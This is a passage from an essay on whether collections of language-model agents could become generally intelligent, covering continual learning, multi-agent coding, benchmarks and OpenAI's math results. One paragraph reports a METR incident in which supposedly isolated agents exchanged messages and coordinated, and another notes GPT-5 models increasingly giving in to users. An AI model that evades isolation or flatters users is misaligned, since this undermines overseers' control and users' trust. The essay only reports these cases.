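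Earlier results support parts of this. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved more of the model's work, which is a form of persistence. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents received sound criticism but didn't act on it properly, which looks like a failure of governance.

It is less clear that the missing part has to be a separate layer. That layer would consist of either ordinary software or more language models. If it is software, its judgement comes from the people who wrote it. If it consists of language models that debate and judge, then by Chang's own account they are more System 1, and he has to explain why several of them under the right rules would amount to System 2. Checking and memory could also become part of the models, as chain of thought did. Chang replies that better reasoning can also mean better excuses. In his tests, models in the GPT-5 series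 became more likely to give in to users as they became more capable, and the rate reached 11.4% with GPT-5.1. That is a reason to doubt that training will supply all the control a model needs, but it concerns one series of models and one kind of failure.

### Firms and their members

People who expect general intelligence from groups of agents often compare them to firms. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a research institute can tackle problems that no single scholar could. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *From AGI to ASI*, but their agents are already general. They ask how AI might progress from systems that match a typical person on most cognitive tasks to a superintelligence. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do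 so in about a tenth of the time.

The comparison with a research institute suits Genewein and colleagues' agents much better than it suits a patchwork of limited agents, because everyone in an institute is generally intelligent before joining it. Employees notice when their instructions make no sense, deal with problems that belong to no department and learn a new job when the old one disappears. An organisation chart can leave out a great deal because employees fill the gaps. A patchwork of limited agents would have to fill them through routing, and a router can't send a problem to the right specialist if no specialist recognises it.

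Firms show how much a division of labour can add. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people made about 48,000 pins a day, though an untrained person working alone could hardly have made 20. He explained that workers became quicker through practice, lost no time changing jobs, and invented machines to help them. The first two reasons hardly apply to copies of a language model, because practice doesn't change frozen weights and a copy can change jobs as soon as it gets a new prompt. Genewein and colleagues similarly observe that efficiency gains in today's AI collectives often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. A developer could, however, train one copy as a specialist and then make thousands of copies of it, which a workshop can't do with a trained worker.

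Agents may also be easier to coordinate than people. Copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, and Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee without layers of managers. But reports from many thousands of employees would not fit in one context window, so the chief executive would need copies of itself to act as managers, reading and summarising the reports.

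Markets are a better precedent for getting a capable system from limited parts. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which traders made random offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss. The market still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as one with human traders, because its rules made up for the traders' lack of intelligence. But this market only matched buyers with sellers. The experiment gives no reason to think that a market of simple agents could write a financial report or prove a theorem, unless some of the agents already could.

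Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of similar language models can achieve more than the same models working separately. They are more confident about how many copies people could run. If effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, kept growing tenfold each year, then in ten years people could run ten billion copies for every one they can run now. That many copies might be enough to produce a superintelligence if the individual models are general, but if the models all lack the same ability, the group would still lack it.

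### Half a million lines in 11 days

The largest collections of agents in 2026 are closer to firms than to markets, because someone set them up for a purpose. For example, Jarred Sumner used AI agents that year to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Sumner was the only engineer, and he directed the agents through about 50 workflows, which are procedures for assigning work and collecting the results.

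That is almost 49,000 lines a day. Sumner would have had to read 1.7 lines a second for eight hours straight each day to read them all, so he can't have checked the port line by line. The agents and the automatic tests must have done most of the checking.

One agent with more time could probably have done much of the same work. At ten tokens a line and 80 tokens a second, it could write half a million lines in less than a day. Reading the old code, running tests and fixing errors would take far longer, but those jobs don't obviously require many agents either. The program is too long for one context window, so a single agent would also have had to divide it into pieces and keep notes. The main advantage of using many agents was probably speed, which matters because few companies would stop developing a product for months while one agent translated it.

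The old program, which had taken years of human work, already specified what every part of the new one should do. Sumner also chose the goal and divided the work. The port required many decisions, because Rust has stricter rules than Zig about how programs use memory, but it was still one kind of task. The result is strong evidence that a collection of agents can complete a very large, well-specified job, but it is little evidence about whether the same collection could have decided to create Bun or designed it.

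### Thousands of agents and no designer

Anthropic has described a research platform with about 30,000 agents, but that number doesn't measure how much the agents depend on one another. If each agent runs a separate experiment for a separate researcher, the platform is more like a group of separate workers than a single mind, and one agent could do the same work by running the experiments one at a time. The platform would be closer to a patchwork if agents regularly built on one another's results and chose what to investigate next. AI research also covers only part of what people do, although it includes programming, statistics, reading and writing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do all of those things and still wrote papers that experts rejected, so adding more agents would not necessarily make a good research group.

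Someone was in charge of all these collections, but the patchwork hypothesis also allows for coordination that nobody planned. In August 2026 METR reported that, during an incident in July, agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and many had joined a common effort. This makes one step of the hypothesis more plausible, because the agents did not need a designer to bring them together. But people had built and started the agents, and the incident concerned one kind of activity. Agents can also organise themselves without gaining any ability that they lacked individually. So monitors who look for busy clusters of agents, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would also have to test what each agent can do alone, given as much time as the whole cluster had.

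## Learning after training and the case for a different architecture

Giving a cluster of agents more time helps only if they can build on what they learn. Language models normally keep their weights frozen while people use them, and some researchers think this stops any number of them from adding up to a general intelligence. The strongest version of the argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence includes learning to do things that nobody prepared the system for.
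2. A frozen model is the same after a task as before it, so a collection has to store whatever it learns outside the models, usually as text.
3. Stored text can give a model facts, but not the understanding and skill that people get from years of practice.
4. So no collection of frozen models could master a field that is really new.

When one model is bad at reading tables, an orchestrator can give the tables to another. It can't get around the inability to learn after training this way, because every model in the collection has frozen weights. The dispute is mostly about whether text given to a model can replace learning through practice.

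### Byrnes's sealed datacenter

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who specialises in brain algorithms, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that training a model by imitation can't give it the ability to keep learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge, which can change how someone thinks about a whole subject. A 15-year-old can become a world expert by 35, and Byrnes thinks no system of notes could replace those 20 years. He also writes that "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5".

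Byrnes's main evidence is that billions of people, over thousands of years, invented language, mathematics, science and the world economy without training data from outside humanity. If a datacenter full of human-like geniuses were sealed for the equivalent of 100 years, he would expect to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy when it opened. To judge whether language models could do the same, he imagines giving a model, in its context window, a huge textbook on a science wildly different from anything in its training data. He thinks the model would be unable to understand, criticise and extend that science. If he is right, longer context windows would not be enough for language models to develop new sciences in the sealed datacenter.

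Byrnes also explains why training on human writing wouldn't teach a model to learn as people do. Suppose a transformer watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The program improves because each round changes its weights. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and ask it to continue the process. It would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing any of its own. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few such changes within its context window, but not that it can imitate millions.

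This argument is about what is practical. A frozen model with enough external memory can run any program, including one that trains a neural network (see the section on universal computation). But one training step for a network with a billion weights takes billions of multiplications. At 80 tokens a second, a model that wrote only one token per multiplication would need 145 days to do a billion of them.

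An agent with a code interpreter could avoid this by writing an ordinary training program and running it. When someone made a similar suggestion, Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the program that keeps updating the weights. That is fair, but his conclusion then applies only to collections of models that aren't allowed to train anything. He says the post makes a narrow point and doesn't show that language models can't lead to superintelligence, though he has written elsewhere that he doesn't expect them to scale to general intelligence.

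The textbook example can also be partly tested. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This is much easier than mastering an alien science, because Kalamang is a human language, but the result shows that a book in the context window can give a model a skill as well as facts.

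### A field that no model has studied

A hypothetical case shows what a collection of frozen models could and couldn't retain. A laboratory discovers materials whose strength depends on the order of heating, stretching and magnetising, and no model has read about anything similar. The laboratory assigns 100 agents to study them, and each agent writes five 2,000-token reports a day. After a year the reports total 365 million tokens, which would fill a million-token context window 365 times.

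The agents could write summaries a twentieth as long, but these would still fill 18 windows. Summaries of the summaries would fit into one window, but with only about five tokens for each report. Notes therefore work well for conclusions such as "heat before stretching" and for definitions of new terms, but not for the many small observations that give an expert a feel for the subject.

Retrieval keeps those details because software can search the full reports. Suppose sample 812 cracks, and the reason is in a report on magnetism that never mentions cracks. An agent that searches for cracks won't find that report, and has no reason to search for magnetism. Someone who had worked with the materials for years might think of magnetism at once.

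The laboratory could also retrain the model every month on the new reports and on exercises based on them. The model might then use the new ideas without looking them up. But anything an agent learned between rounds of training would stay only in the notes until the next round, and a false conclusion in the training data would reach all 100 agents at once.

| Method | What it can carry | What it can lose |
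|---|---|---|
| Notes | Conclusions, procedures and definitions | Details that seemed unimportant when the agent wrote the note |
| Retrieval | Any detail that an agent thinks of looking for | Connections that nobody suspects |
| Periodic retraining | Concepts and skills that the model can use without looking them up | Recent lessons, and older abilities that the new training overwrites |

The collection could use all three methods together. It would probably become useful in the field, and might master the field if retraining succeeded. But if engineers choose the training data and decide when a new version is good enough, the collection isn't doing all of its own learning.

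### What LeCun, Marcus and Sutton think is missing

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) traces his research from convolutional neural networks to energy-based models. An energy-based model gives a low score to things that fit together, such as a situation and a plausible outcome, and a high score to things that don't. The design LeCun published in 2022 includes models of this kind. Its central part is a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action. If someone pushes a glass off a table, for example, it should predict that the glass will break, but not where every piece will land. The system plans by comparing the predicted results of several courses of action before it takes one.

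Language models can do some of this in text or code. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that predicted the patrols in a maze. But a small grid is far simpler than a kitchen. In Kelly and colleagues' test of elementary prompts, most of the errors came from visual perception. So LeCun's criticism is more convincing for physical work than for mathematics or programming.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the missing part is symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to symbols. A program that adds two numbers works for numbers nobody has added before, while a network that learned addition from examples may fail on unusual ones. In a 2025 essay, Marcus argued that leading models increasingly relied on symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, to get past the limits of pure language models. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even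 longer* contrasts this with an OpenAI model that scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad without such tools. This result shows that a model can do a lot of exact reasoning without them, but not that they are unnecessary in general.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks agents should learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations of the world. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning.

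The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys older abilities. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values so that the network stays able to learn. But a network that learns new things easily can still forget old ones, so this is not yet a cure.

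Sutton's criticism is the most serious of the three for collections of models. An engineer could, in principle, add LeCun's world model or Marcus's symbolic tools as components. Sutton wants the learning to happen inside the agent, so adding more frozen components wouldn't satisfy him.

### Replies based on memory and retraining

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more optimistic. Byrnes reads him as thinking longer context windows might be enough.

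A reader of Byrnes's post defended external memory with the example of an agent that stores a user's favourite colour in a database and can look it up at any time. Such a database could eventually hold the contents of 1,000 textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered that this isn't the kind of learning he means. The reader has a point, because a system that used all those textbooks well would be extremely capable, whether or not that counted as learning. But Byrnes doubts that it could use them well.

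*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes improving external memory with two loops. One updates the stored knowledge after each experience, and the other uses the agent's results to improve how it manages that knowledge. The paper also describes how large memories can go wrong when searches return irrelevant material, bad entries accumulate, or old lessons become harmful because the tasks have changed.

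Giving one model's memories to another can also make the second model perform worse than it does with no memory, according to an earlier finding discussed in *Learning on the Job* (2026). The memories contain the first model's shortcuts as well as knowledge of the task. In a collection of different models, what one member writes down may therefore not help the rest.

Retraining is a more direct answer to Byrnes because it changes the weights. According to the publication Transformer, developers have to train a model again on everything it already knew, plus the new material. One of its readers called this an exaggeration, because developers can continue training an existing model and mix in older data. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI calls agents' note-taking quite revolutionary, but says that retraining a model from scratch on everything it has accumulated can make much deeper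 connections.

Human knowledge grew over many generations, not inside one long-lived brain. Each generation learned from the last, discovered a little more and taught the next. Developers could similarly train each new model on what millions of copies of the previous one had discovered. This is a good reply to the claim that collections of language models must stop learning, but a weaker defence of frozen models, because the knowledge grows only when someone trains a new one. This method also depends on sorting true discoveries from false ones, which is easiest in fields with reliable checks.

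### Earlier predictions and OpenAI's manuscripts

Confident predictions about what language models can't do have a poor record. *Cargo Cult AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, claimed that a neural network's predictions apply only to scenarios covered in its training, and that there was good reason to believe language models would never be scientific without new algorithms. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao considered Olympiad problems too hard for AI to solve in real time, and prediction markets gave AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold that year. The following month, OpenAI announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

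The best recent evidence is a set of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for every family published. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects and a result on the Riemann zeta function that people edited to make it easier to read.

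According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a computer-checked version in Lean, the proof-checking language that Miller used. The rest depend on human readers, and OpenAI says some may contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or important, and the formal statement can be wrong, as one of Miller's was.

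International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Independent mathematicians had not confirmed either when the article appeared. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

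A smaller release in August is easier to assess. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an early version of Astra, and each has a Lean certificate. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the rest are strong evidence that a language model can produce mathematics that isn't in its training data. That refutes the simplest claim about novelty, that these models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read, but it leaves Byrnes's argument mostly intact. The problems came from existing fields whose definitions mathematicians had already worked out, and each took hours rather than years. Byrnes had already allowed that future models might reproduce what sealed geniuses would do in a minute. A better test of his argument would be whether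 the model could invent a new theory for its first result and use it for its three-hundredth.

The manuscripts also offer little support for using collections of models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly all of them came from one agent responding to one prompt. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Many agents may have achieved what one could not in that case, but the extra computation could also explain it.

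### Two tests of learning from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents improve as they work. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with confusing conventions, such as listing prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so remembering the conventions helps. Some of the conventions change halfway through the task.

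The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience. They defined its gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20% without experience and 40% with it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its gain is 25%. The table shows some of the results.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Average cost |
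|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Keeps its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Keeps the full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
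| Keeps its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. That is true of most systems in the table, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history. The tasks were also short, with tens of problems each, and keeping the full history becomes infeasible long before it reaches 365 million tokens.

The agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. In the task on disease studies, where misleading correlations hid the useful pattern, the best system learned almost nothing. Some systems improved while conditions stayed the same but carried over hardly anything when conditions changed. These are failures to learn the right lesson, so a larger memory alone wouldn't fix them.

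*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels. Later levels build on knowledge from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The agents kept their notes and skills from task to task, while the models' weights stayed frozen. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's result by only 5.3 percentage points.

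These scores reflect both learning and the model's initial ability. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass 46% of the levels, very close to the actual figures. If later levels are harder, however, a constant success rate could mean that the agent was learning just fast enough to keep up. A comparison with agents that started each level without experience would help separate learning from initial ability.

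### Models whose weights change in use

Some researchers are trying to build learning into the model itself. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. The Google researchers' design, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update their own weights at different speeds while the model reads.

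Suppose one block updates every 16 tokens, a second every 512 and a third every 8,192. Over 8,192 tokens, the first block updates 512 times, the second 16 times and the third once. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it learned. The slower blocks may still have that knowledge, and some versions of the design let them pass it back. Hope also contains a smaller part that learns how to change itself. A second version, Hope-Attention, replaces this part with ordinary transformer attention.

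| Test | Transformer | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on eight sets of common-sense and language questions | 53.4% | 58.0% | Not reported |
| Finding one long code in 16,000 tokens | 40.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Finding the right one of many labelled items in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 14.8% | 60.8% |
| Judging whether a string has an odd number of 1s, harder set | 0% | 100% | Not reported |

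The scores in the first row come from models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hope did better on general questions and on keeping track of a changing state, which is hard for transformers that answer in one pass. It did much worse at finding exact details in a long text, because attention has access to every earlier token while Hope has to compress the text.

The most relevant test involved translating two languages, Kalamang and Manchu. Ordinary learning from the context window worked reasonably well when a model had to learn only one of them, but its translations became much worse when it had to learn both in turn. Hope with three extra levels of memory recovered almost all of the loss. It also did better at learning new categories of text than a method that leaves the model unchanged and adds an external learner. For these tests, Behrouz and colleagues adapted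 existing Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a developer may not have to train a new model from scratch.

They say they have not "solved" forgetting, because any network with limited capacity has to lose something when it compresses new information. It is unclear how long the learning would last. In one version of the design, the faster blocks return to their starting values when a text ends, and none of the experiments resembles a year of work in a new field.

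Later work has made some progress and found new problems. A survey from August, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), lists papers such as *Language models need sleep* (2026), on models that modify themselves and consolidate their memories. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies Hope's self-modifying part to images. Its updates became unstable without limits, so the researchers had to control the size of each step. This instability would matter more in a system that kept changing for years.

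Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, released in February 2026, instead trains a separate network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of extra weights for a language model. A reader suggested it to Byrnes as a counterexample, but he didn't think it was the open-ended learning he had in mind.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters diagnoses its own failures and edits its weights without the usual training methods. It then does significantly better on 490 problems it has not seen, with no new prompt and no extra computation per answer. In the published example, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered. An edit that stops such loops is valuable, but it may just let the model use an ability it already had, much as the memory settings did for Astra. Each session started from the original weights, so improvements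 did not accumulate from one session to the next as a person's learning does.

If models like these become reliable, the copies in a collection would gradually diverge as they learn on the job, which should make their errors less correlated. Sharing skills would also become harder, because merging a thousand sets of changes into one model without losing any is much harder than copying a file.

### Where composition ends

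Once a collection includes search, proof checkers and trainable memory, it isn't obvious whether it is still a collection of language models or a new architecture. *Continual Learning Exam* has a useful notation for this. It writes θ for the main model's weights, s for everything else the system retains, and e for a new experience. Learning is then an update U:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

In a frozen collection, only s changes. A simple rule would be to call a system a composition if θ stays fixed and a new architecture if θ changes. By this rule, an agent with a notebook is a composition and Hope is a new architecture.

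Hope's fast and slow memories can also be imitated outside the language model. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) does this with two stores of earlier prompts and answers. On 310 prompts, the system could use a stored answer about 48% of the time. This saves computation but doesn't change how the model thinks, so the system resembles Hope mainly in its layout.

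The rule also gives an odd result for trainable memory. If a small network learns which notes to retrieve, its weights count as part of s because they are outside the main model. One could enlarge that network until it did most of the reasoning, and the system would still count as a composition under the rule. It may be more informative to replace the language model and see how much of the learning remains. If nearly all of it does, the learning was in the surrounding system. The difficulty of transferring memories between models suggests that the learning will often be partly in the model and partly in the surrounding system.

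Search and proof checkers are easier to classify because adding them doesn't change the models. But Marcus considers a language model with a code interpreter to be already a hybrid of neural and symbolic AI. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says companies are recognising that combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics is the key to general intelligence. An engineer could just as accurately describe such a system as language models with a good tool.

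The label matters most for a collection that trains its own successors. Such a system could consist entirely of language models and ordinary software, and Byrnes's argument doesn't rule it out. But most of its long-term learning would come from the training program, and if that program worked well, a single model with the same program might learn just as much. Comparing the collection with the single model at equal cost would show what the other models added. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that remember through text, and Behrouz and colleagues tested only small models, so neither study can answer this question.
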